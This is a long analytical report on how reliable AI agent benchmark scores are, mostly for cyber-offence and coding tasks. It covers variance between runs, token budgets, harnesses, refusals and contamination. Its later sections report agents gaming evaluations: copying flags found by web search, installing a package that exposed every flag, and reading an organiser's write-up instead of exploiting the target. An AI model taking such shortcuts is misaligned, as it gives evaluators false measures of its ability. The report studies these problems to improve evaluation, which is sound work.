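DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% over ten runs in R2E-Gym. For that score on 500 tasks, the usual single-run formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, or a variance of about 4.5. The measured standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, or a variance of 2.25, so about half the variance came from the runs and half from differences between tasks. That matches the rule of thumb from Wang at Meta, but ten runs give only a rough estimate. The true standard deviation between runs could plausibly be as low as 1.0 point, which would put the runs' share of the variance at about a quarter.

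### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

At temperature 0, a model always chooses its most probable token. But in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of scores was higher at temperature 0 than at the normal temperature in four of the six pairings of model and harness, and unchanged in the other two. Ten runs per setting are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but there is no sign that it makes them more stable. DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's barely changed.

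The remaining randomness comes from rounding differences. Because a computer rounds as it adds, the order in which it adds numbers slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

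In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the pagination code in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in one file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, read the code more carefully and succeeded.

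The example shows how a small difference can grow. It doesn't show that the choice of verb decided the outcome, since another run that began with "Let me search" might have succeeded. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the normal temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Many tasks still ended the same way every time. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce more variation, but they didn't test this.

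The environment also adds randomness. *ContractBench* (2026) ran agents at temperature 0 with a simulated clock and fixed seeds, the starting values for random-number generators. Still, 13.4% of 733 model-task pairs gave mixed results, mostly on a few tasks where timing mattered. Fixed seeds can also leave part of the system uncontrolled. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examines a simulation in which trained programs, not language models, defend a network. The same command with the same seeds scored −196.5 and then −181, because the seeds controlled the simulated network but not the defenders' choices.

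### Retries for attackers, consistency for defenders

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (five successes in five) of 15.5%. In a typical set of five attempts, it therefore solved another 37.4% of the tasks in some attempts but not all, and failed the remaining 47.1% every time.

If every task had been equally hard, with a 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 0.5%. If the agent had always solved the same tasks, both would have been 34.4%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

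If the 500 tasks were break-ins instead of repairs, an attacker who could try each target five times would get into 53% of them, so the average single-attempt rate of 34% would understate the threat. A defender who needed the agent to do the same job correctly five times in a row could rely on it for only 15.5% of jobs.

Retries usually help a defender less than an attacker because, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench*, a repair isn't proof of its own success, as a break-in is. It may block one attack and leave similar ones open. A defender with thorough tests can still retry and keep a repair that passes. Without them, five attempts may produce five different repairs and no way to choose between them.

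CWE-bench has 250 tasks in which the agent must find and repair flaws that the researchers added to real software. The agent doesn't know what kind of flaw to look for or where it is. Each agent made four attempts per task:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% |

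GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are almost equally useful to someone who can make four attempts and recognise a correct repair. Astra is far better for someone who needs a correct repair every time, since it solved 138 tasks on all four attempts and Flash solved 92. Astra also solved six more tasks on all four attempts than Opus 5.5, but that small difference could be due to chance.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends reporting the worst result and how often the agent makes a serious security error alongside the average, because the same agent may write safe code in one run and vulnerable code in the next.

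### Consistency on easy and hard questions

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose publishing a measure of consistency next to each score. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. With B for the variance between tasks and W for the variance between runs of the same task:

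ICC = B / (B + W)

An ICC of 1 means repeated runs always agree, and 0 means all the variation is luck. DeepSWE-preview's even split corresponds to an ICC of about 0.5.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of research and reasoning questions with three levels of difficulty. Both models in the table could search the web. The last column is calculated from B and the ICC.

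| Model and level | Accuracy | ICC | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4o, Level 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.185 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5, Level 2 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.187 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.160 | 0.094 |

Both models had their lowest ICC on the hardest questions, but for different reasons. GPT-5 became less consistent from run to run, as W rose from 0.054 to 0.094. GPT-4o's results varied less from run to run on Level 3 than on Level 1 because it nearly always failed. Its ICC still fell because the questions also differed less from one another, so B shrank even more than W.

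The ICC is therefore a poor test of whether an improvement is real, although Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.50, while GPT-4o with web search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.74. GPT-5's gain fails their rule, but with 64 attempts per question, luck between runs contributes only about half a point to each model's standard error. The 14-point gain on those questions is far too large to be explained by that luck.

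They also recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for a stable ICC, and at least 32 for complex reasoning. The ICC estimate for GPT-4o on Level 1 fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. Much of that drop comes from their formula, which counts some of the random variation in each question's average as a difference between questions. Subtracting that variation would give a less biased estimate from fewer runs.

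### Repeated runs on security tasks

In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), researchers had the same agent try twice to reproduce 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. It succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. The totals are close, but it reproduced 11 of the vulnerabilities only in the first run and 7 only in the second.

Two runs like these give a rough estimate of W. An agent with probability p of solving a task gets different results on two attempts with probability 2p(1 − p), so W can be estimated as half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. These runs disagreed on 18% of tasks, which gives a W of 0.09 and a standard deviation between runs of √(0.09 / 100), or 3 percentage points.

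*MobileCybench* (2026) also reports two attempts per task. Its agents attack Android apps, either through a malicious app on the same phone or from outside. Five agents each faced 50 combinations of app, attack type and access to source code. Of the 250 pairs of attempts, 47 succeeded both times and 30 succeeded only once.

| Benchmark and agent | Tasks | Runs | Average pass rate | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Share of variance from runs |
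|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-to-PoC | 100 | 2 | 54% | 3.0 | 36% |
| MobileCybench, typical agent | 50 | 2 | 25% | 3.5 | 32% |
| CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra | 250 | 4 | 64% | 1.3–1.5 | 19–26% |
| CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 250 | 4 | 67% | 1.6–1.9 | 30–40% |
| CWE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 250 | 4 | 58% | 1.9–2.2 | 38–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 500 | 10 | 34% | 1.5 | 50% |

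The standard deviations for the security benchmarks are estimates based on the number of tasks with mixed results. The estimate for CWE-bench is a range because its published totals don't separate tasks with one, two or three successes.

Puzzle benchmarks show similar inconsistency. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint exercise by government testing bodies in which two unnamed models attempted each of 79 InterCode-CTF puzzles ten times. One model had mixed results on 57% of the puzzles and the other on 49%. These shares aren't comparable with the 18% from Patch-to-PoC, because an agent is more likely to produce a mixed result in ten attempts than in two. The exercise found that uncertainty levelled off after about five attempts. Compared with a single attempt, averaging five removes 80% of the run-to-run variance and averaging ten removes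 90%.

Small test sets make it easy to mistake chance for a real effect. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested small models three times on each of ten CyberGym tasks. One model ran at full numerical precision and in two compressed versions. The full version succeeded in 14 of 30 runs, the moderately compressed one in 18 and the most compressed one in 15. Compression is unlikely to help at first and then hurt, so the differences are more likely due to chance.

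Their transcripts also suggest that chance can affect the outcome late in a task. In almost every run they examined, including failures, the agent identified the right function and the right kind of flaw. Success depended on whether it could then produce a working input. The pattern was similar in MobileCybench. When an agent succeeded twice and the researchers could identify the flaws it used, they were the same both times in 42 of 44 cases, although the agent's code differed.

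How often a success can be repeated also depends on the type of attack. After a successful first attempt, MobileCybench's agents succeeded again in 20 of 22 cases when attacking from outside, but in only 27 of 41 when using a malicious app, where timing and setup varied more. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) tests a system that rebuilds vulnerable software and then attacks it, and most of the variation came from the rebuilding. Retries kept adding successes until about the seventh run, whereas in Patch-to-PoC they stopped adding successes after the third.

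The arithmetic from the programming study also applies to security benchmarks. If an agent had the same W as DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, its standard deviation between runs would be about 5.3 points on Cybench's 40 tasks and 0.9 points on CyberGym's 1,507. But W can't be assumed to be the same, because it depends on both the agent and the tasks, and it shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of ordinary computer use, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% over five runs and got the same score every time on 48 of 50 tasks.

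None of these benchmarks can provide a W for a cyber range, where an agent may lose hours of work to a single early mistake. Evaluators have to measure W by running the range itself repeatedly, as AISI did with The Last Ones and Zero Energy.

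## How budgets, harnesses, retries and refusals change a score

To measure how much a test condition matters, an evaluator has to change it and keep everything else the same. AISI has done this with token budgets on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network, by recording how many steps an agent has completed at each point in a run. One run of 100 million tokens therefore also shows how far the agent would have got with 1 million or 10 million.

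### Scores that rise with the budget

In AISI's curves, Claude Mythos Preview was still completing more steps when its runs reached 100 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven earlier models, found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the full attack on the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million tokens, AISI would have reported no complete runs for Mythos Preview instead of three in ten.

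Budgets matter on shorter tasks too. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If T is the token limit, the relationship is:

success rate = a + b × log₂(T)

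AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, so b, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. If a rival scored 35%, its lead over the 30% score would be smaller than the gain from one doubling, and a reader who didn't know both budgets couldn't tell which model was better. At the same rate, the first model would need about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt to reach 60%.

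An agent's true success rate under one token limit is a lower bound on its rate under a larger one. An attempt that succeeds within 10 million tokens also succeeds under a limit of 50 million, and one that runs out of tokens might have succeeded with more. If the success rate is still rising as the agent approaches the limit, a larger budget would raise it further. An observed score can still exceed the true rate by luck.

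*ExploitGym* set its budget in hours, usually two per task. Under that limit, Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. The researchers then gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 had about 15 successful exploits after half an hour and added almost none after that, but Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours.

The published overlaps between models imply that together they solved 190 different tasks in the two-hour runs. The six-hour runs raised the total to 239. If the six-hour runs were fresh attempts, the models solved some of the 49 extra tasks because they had a second try, not because they had more time.

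Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first, and newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI estimates that the best models' time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizon is about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

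### Choosing what to limit

Lee and Brumley limit ExploitBench attempts to 300 turns because a spending limit penalises expensive models and a time limit penalises models on slow servers. They cite ExploitGym, where the number of turns varied about eightfold between models under the same two-hour limit.

Most of that spread came from agents stopping early. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 54 calls per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 444, but Opus 4.7 typically stopped after 14 minutes, often after concluding that the bug couldn't be exploited. The models' calls per minute differed by a factor of about 2.6, so the same time limit would still allow some models more calls than others.

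Lee and Brumley found that the number of tokens a model writes per turn varied about threefold, so equal turn limits can allow very different amounts of output. Equal token limits can also mean very unequal costs. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a range run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

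### What the harness adds

ExploitBench's second variant adds prompts to the plain one. They remind the agent to submit its work after 50 turns without doing so, tell it to wrap up when it has used 75% of its turns, and ask it to continue if it stops early. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model got at least as far as Tier 3 (some control over data inside the sandbox) in the best of three attempts:

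| Model | Plain | With extra prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.5 in the plain variant but far lower in the variant with the prompts. The prompts may not have caused Gemini's drop, because about three times as many of its attempts ended early when the connection to the model failed. With the prompts, Mythos Preview reached Tier 3 on two more bugs but ran its own code on two fewer (16 instead of 18). Both changes are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

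Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The model reached Tier 3 on 20 bugs and ran its own code on one, which it never did in the common harness. The average cost per attempt fell from $51 to $10.

A shared harness makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models, though it may suit some models better than others. A developer's own harness is closer to what customers and attackers would use, but the score then reflects both the model and the developer's engineering. ExploitGym ran each model in a recommended harness, such as Claude Code for Claude models. Cheng and colleagues write that all the models had identical prompts, but the ExploitGym paper says that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file, so its 37-task lead over GPT-5.5 includes any effect of that file.

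The harness also determines what happens when an agent stops early. Lee and Brumley argued that a shortage of turns didn't explain most failures, since many attempts ended with turns left. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* tested what happens when such attempts continue, using two newer open models and a limit of 2,000 turns.

Under ExploitBench's original rule, an attempt ends when the model replies without using a tool. About 93% of attempts by one of the models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ended this way before reaching the limit. These are its scores on the 21 bugs for which Mythos Preview had built a full exploit, as the share of capabilities it demonstrated across three attempts:

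| What the harness did | MiMo's score |
|---|---|
| Ended the attempt when the model stopped | 32.4% |
| Told the model to continue, and summarised its work when the record grew too long | 53.3% |
| Also restarted it from a summary after repeated stops, and labelled claims that something was impossible as unproven | 67.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on the same bugs but had only 300 turns, so it's unclear which model would do better under equal conditions. The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, more than 40% of its turns were attempts to stop. A curve can therefore flatten because the agent keeps trying to stop, and a different harness might make it rise again.

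The consultancy Booz Allen reports an even larger harness effect. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), it had 18 models, without supporting software, attack a network and look for software flaws. Claude Mythos scored 80 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13. The company says Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when given an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a 67-point gap, but Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness, so the size of the effect is unknown. Booz Allen released these results alongside a security product.

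### What a success costs

*Beyond Success Rate*, from July 2026, compares the cost of success on attack and defence tasks. The attack tasks are 39 Cybench puzzles, and the defence tasks are 31 questions from "Boss of the SOC", a public competition in which players search a company's security logs to reconstruct a website defacement and a ransomware attack. The questions are worth 10,300 points in total, and each wrong answer reveals a hint, which lowers the score.

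Every model made three attempts at each task in the same basic harness, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The harness didn't show the agents their spending limit. Costs cover model fees and, on defence tasks, paid lookups in outside databases.

| Model | Attack: pass rate | Attack: cost per solved task | Defence: share of points | Defence: cost per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
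| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | 91.4% | $4.70 |

GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.8 on both success and cost in attack tasks, but worse on both in defense tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved attack task because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts, and refusals cost almost nothing.

The study's attack costs overstate the cost of one success, because the study appears to divide the cost of all three passes through the puzzles by the average number solved in one pass. If the totals covered only one pass, DeepSeek v4 Pro would have averaged $1.70 per attempt, which is above the $0.75 limit. Dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, which is how Irregular defines cost per success, gives about $0.39 for GPT-5.5.

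The researchers then replayed the records as if each attempt had stopped at $0.80. On the attack tasks, spending beyond $0.80 had added 18.8 points to Opus 4.8's score (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1) but only 2.6 to GPT-5.5's (0 to 6.0). GPT-5.5's lead narrowed from 36 points at $0.80 to about 20 at the full limit.

A larger budget helped less in defence. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0% with a budget of $2.10 per question and 73.9% in a separate run with $4.20. The defence scores may also partly measure memory. Given only the questions, without the logs, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%.

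AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success to choose a budget. This cost is high when the limit is too low for most attempts to succeed, falls as the limit rises, and climbs again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that still fail. But the budget with the lowest cost per success may be too small to measure capability. DeepSeek v4 Flash's successful attacks cost about $0.34 each under the $0.80 limit. Raising the limit to $2.10 produced 12 more successes at about $1.54 each, which a determined attacker would pay even if a buyer might not.

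### One retry and a one-task lead

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) ranks agents on 100 private web tasks. Each agent gets no source code or hints and has to prove four successive steps of an attack. If its first attempt fails, it gets a retry, and the ranking counts a success on either attempt.

On November 25, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 tasks, ahead of Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. Flash had the best first-attempt score, 17, so a single-run ranking would have put it at least level with Opus 5. The retry added four tasks to Flash's total and at least five to Opus 5's.

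A retry helps inconsistent agents most. If an agent solves a task with probability p, a second independent attempt raises its chance to 1 − (1 − p)², a gain of p(1 − p). The average of this gain over the tasks is W, the variance between runs. Flash gained four tasks out of 100 from a second attempt, so its W is roughly 0.04. The standard deviation of its first-attempt score is therefore about two tasks, and a one-task lead is well within that range.

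Opus 5's run cost $923 and Flash's cost $33, but Flash used 6.6 times as many tokens. A dollar limit would therefore favour Flash, while a token limit would favour Opus 5.

BB Arena sells similar tasks for training AI models, so it has an interest in showing that such tasks are hard and useful. Outsiders can't check the private tasks. BB Arena tested 31 configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) but left 11 unranked because safety refusals had stopped each of them on more than ten tasks. Opus 5 therefore ranks first only among the remaining 20 configurations.

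### Refusal and inability

When refusals count as failures, a pass rate combines two quantities:

pass rate = share of attempts not refused × success rate on those attempts

An agent that refuses 40% of attempts and solves 90% of the rest scores 54%, the same as an agent that never refuses and solves 54% of attempts. If the developer gave approved users a version of the first agent without refusals, that version could score about 90%, while the second agent's score would stay the same. The 54% fairly describes how useful each agent is to an ordinary customer, but it is a poor guide to the danger if the safeguards fail.

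Leaving out the refused attempts doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Success Rate* tested three GPT-5.6 models on Cybench before and after OpenAI verified the researchers' account:

| Model | Before, refusals as failures | Before, refusals left out | After, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 100% (11 of 11) | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 99% (77 of 78) | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 87% (93 of 107) | 72.6% |

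Sol looked almost incapable when refusals counted as failures and perfect when they were left out. The attempts a model doesn't refuse may involve easier tasks. The study also labelled an attempt as a refusal only if it failed, so leaving out refusals removed failures but never successes.

The later scores don't reflect ability alone either. Sol's defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between the two tests, although it had refused nothing in the first. Verification is unlikely to have caused the drop, so something else had probably changed, which is why the researchers describe the comparison as observational.

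Other evaluators try to work around refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI repeated the attempt. The ExploitGym researchers used special access programmes that turned off the developers' safety filters. Even so, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 23 times because of their training.

When the researchers switched OpenAI's default filters back on and used ordinary prompts, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first command in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The model solved 120 of the 898 tasks with the filters off, but the public product, which has them on, solved none.

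### What evaluators report

Developers' reports vary in how much they disclose. The reports of CyberGym results for Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber give too little detail about budgets and harnesses for a fair comparison. Cheng and colleagues give more detail about Anthropic's exploit tests, including the turn and time limits, the number of trials and who ran the models. They give a confidence interval only for the stolen-money results, at the 90% level. A 90% interval is typically about 16% narrower than a 95% interval for the same data, so readers need to know the level before comparing error bars.

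Government testers at UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published 95% intervals for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in their joint report *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

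According to the assessment, the closed US models ran with their safeguards disabled, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap. However, the assessment doesn't give a turn limit, harness or number of attempts for ExploitBench, or name the leading US models.

On The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts. One success in ten has a 95% Wilson interval of 2% to 40%. The best US models had completed it six and seven times in ten. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06 for the comparison with six successes and p = 0.02 for the comparison with seven. The US models also completed more steps on average, at 28.5.

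None of these intervals covers the effect of the test conditions. AISI said it hadn't tuned the setup for the open models it tested earlier and had probably slightly underestimated them. If that was also true for Kimi K3, running it more times would have narrowed the error bars without correcting the score.

A reader needs the following beside any pass rate:

- the exact model version, and whether its safeguards were on
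- the number of tasks, how the evaluator chose them, and what counted as success
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or a best result
- the harness, including its tools, prompts and rule for ending an attempt
- the budget, the share of attempts that reached it, and the share that stopped early
- the number of refusals and technical failures, and how the score treats them
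- the cost of all attempts, including failures
- a confidence interval, its level, and whether it covers the choice of tasks, variation between runs, or both

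## What transcripts show about passes and failures

A pass rate reported with all of these details can still fail to measure an agent's ability. GLM-5.3's 85.3% on CyberGym has a 95% interval of 83.5% to 87.1%, and the interval would be just as narrow if the model had copied every answer from the internet. To find out how an agent passed or why it failed, someone has to read the transcript, which records the agent's commands, their output and any reasoning it wrote.

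Grading errors run in both directions. Let s be the share of tasks on which an agent really does what the benchmark's designers wanted to test. Let f be the share of those successes that the grader fails, and e the share of the other tasks that it passes anyway. Then:

reported pass rate = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × e

Ding and Wu's check of GLM-5.3 gives rough values of f and e for CyberGym. They judged that the model triggered the intended bug on 1,207 tasks. The grader failed 20 of those, so f is about 2%, and passed 99 of the other 300, so e is about 33%. If another model had the same f and e, the reported gap between the two models would be 1 − f − e, or about 65%, of the true gap.

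The rates may also differ between models. If f is zero, an agent with an s of 80% and an e of 30% scores 86%. It would rank above a better agent with an s of 82% and an e of 10%, which scores 83.8%.

### A perfect score on old bugs

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected contamination: Astra might have learned about the benchmark's old, public bugs in training. One transcript supports this suspicion. Astra was given a description of a 2023 flaw in V8 and its fix, but failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code.

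OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The two tests also differ in other ways, so Astra's 61-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much it had memorised.

One difference is that the scoring behind the 100% gives full marks for a bug if any of five attempts succeeds, while the 39.0% must be some kind of average, because 39.0% of 20 bugs isn't a whole number. It would fit 78 successes in 200 trials, and Sol's 5.5% would fit 11 in 200. The 200 trials could be ten attempts per bug, or five in each of two settings, since the test covers both V8 and official Chrome releases.

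If Astra had a 39% chance of solving each bug on every attempt, it would solve 92% of them at least once in five attempts. If it always solved the same eight bugs and almost never the others, its best-of-five score would be about 40%. The change in scoring could therefore explain most of the drop or almost none of it, and results for each bug would show which is true.

The new bugs may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some of them may not allow an agent to run its own code under the test's rules, so a perfect score may be impossible. Anthropic says the 41 older bugs come from a list called the V8 Exploit Tracker. They may have been easier to exploit from the start. Sol's score also depended on the test's limits. It rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed some, including a cap of 300 turns.

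Chance can't explain a fall from near 100% to 39%, even with only 20 bugs. In the worst case, where every attempt at a given bug has the same result, the standard error is √(0.39 × 0.61 / 20), or 11 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 60%. That is far below 100%, but too wide for a precise estimate of how often Astra could exploit new V8 bugs in general.

Memory probably accounts for some of the drop, but how much can't be worked out from the published figures. To measure it, OpenAI would have to score both sets the same way and match the old bugs to the new ones on difficulty and defences. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during the test on the new set and used them in its exploits, so its work there wasn't just recall.

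### Looking up the answer

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) distinguishes contamination, which happens in training, from cheating, which happens during the test when a model relies on someone's published solution instead of solving the puzzle. To see how often cheating happens, the researchers ran three models on 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, with up to three attempts per puzzle. They used the D-CIPHER harness, first as it was and then with a web search tool.

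Search raised the average score from 12.6% to 24.1%, or from 68 solves to 130 across the three models. The transcripts contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published write-up. In one case, the agent installed a software package that the benchmark's authors had published. The package gave access to every flag, and the agent printed the one it needed. Search added 62 solves, fewer than the 71 cheating attempts, so copying could account for the entire gain.

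Those 71 cases are sometimes mistaken for memorisation. He and colleagues write in their survey that the study detected "71 memorization events" and found a 29% drop in success after their removal. The 29% comes from a separate experiment without the search tool, in which Lee and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt: "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together solved 49 puzzles out of a possible 360 without the instruction and 35 with it, a drop of 29%.

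Lee and colleagues take this drop as a sign that much of the original success came from remembered solutions. That is possible, but an instruction to avoid "any pre-trained knowledge" can't remove solutions a model has memorized, and it might also discourage the model from using ordinary security knowledge. The drop could also be due to chance. A test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a p-value of 0.10. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison would show a significant difference only if fewer than about 51 of the 360 results changed between the two sets.

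Other evidence comes from agents entered in five live competitions in 2025, whose 176 puzzles had no published solutions yet. Across three models and two harnesses, the agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live puzzles and 14.4% of the older NYU puzzles. All six combinations of model and harness did better on the NYU puzzles.

As with Astra, the new tasks might have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the contests' difficulty using weights from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, and found it roughly similar. They call the measure coarse and their conclusion suggestive. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so contamination may have raised all the scores without changing the order. The live ranking is based on very few solves, though: 26 for GPT-4.1, 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

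### Flags without a break-in

An agent can also get a flag without an attack, a remembered solution or a web search if the puzzle leaves the flag where the agent can read it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, from August 2026, traces where each flag came from in 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 puzzles. The puzzles come from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a set from the training site HackTheBox, and a small benchmark called CTFTiny.

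The study's software puts each transcript in order and finds the step where the flag first appears. An AI judge then looks for the first step that genuinely exploits the target. A flag that comes from the target counts as a genuine solution if it follows such a step, and as exposed otherwise. If the flag first appears in the agent's own reasoning, people decide whether the agent worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

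| Benchmark | Attempts that produced a flag | Share of those flags with a demonstrated attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| HackTheBox | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

These are medians across the six models. In total, the agents recovered 1,056 flags. About 770 followed a demonstrated attack, and human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out another 115 by reasoning. Of the remaining 171 flags, 151 were exposed and 17 came from memory or an outside source. If only demonstrated attacks counted, each model's score would fall by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points.

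The median of 36% in the Cybench row is surprisingly low, given that *Beyond Success Rate* reports Cybench scores of 94.1% for GPT-5.5 and 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, two of the models in this study. In one transcript, Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server it had to attack, so it read the flag in the competition organisers' write-up, which was in their public code repository. If other servers were also unreachable, that would explain both the low score and the high share of flags found without an attack. The problem would then be this study's setup, and the 62% wouldn't apply to Cybench results from elsewhere.

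Another weakness of the classification is that it doesn't compare the agent's route with an official solution, so the judge has to infer what counts as an exploit. On a very easy puzzle, running a standard tool that prints the flag may be the intended solution, and the study acknowledges that even human reviewers can't always tell. InterCode-CTF's high-school puzzles probably include many such cases.

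Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of the "exposed" ones. If those rates held for all the flags, about 50 would move from genuine to exposed and about 20 the other way, lowering the genuine share only from 73% to about 70%. The verdict on any single puzzle is less certain than the overall share.

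The method also almost never detects when an agent remembers an old exploit and runs it against the target, because the attack is real and the judge counts it as a genuine solution. The 17 cases of recall and lookup are therefore a minimum. Recall might not matter to a defender, since a remembered exploit works just as well on an unpatched system, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the score to predict how an agent will handle new flaws.

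A keyword search can't replace this kind of reading. The study used one to classify each flag by the command that first revealed it, and the search picked out 28% of the genuine solutions and 29% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be part of careful analysis in one transcript and reveal the answer by luck in another, depending on what came before it.

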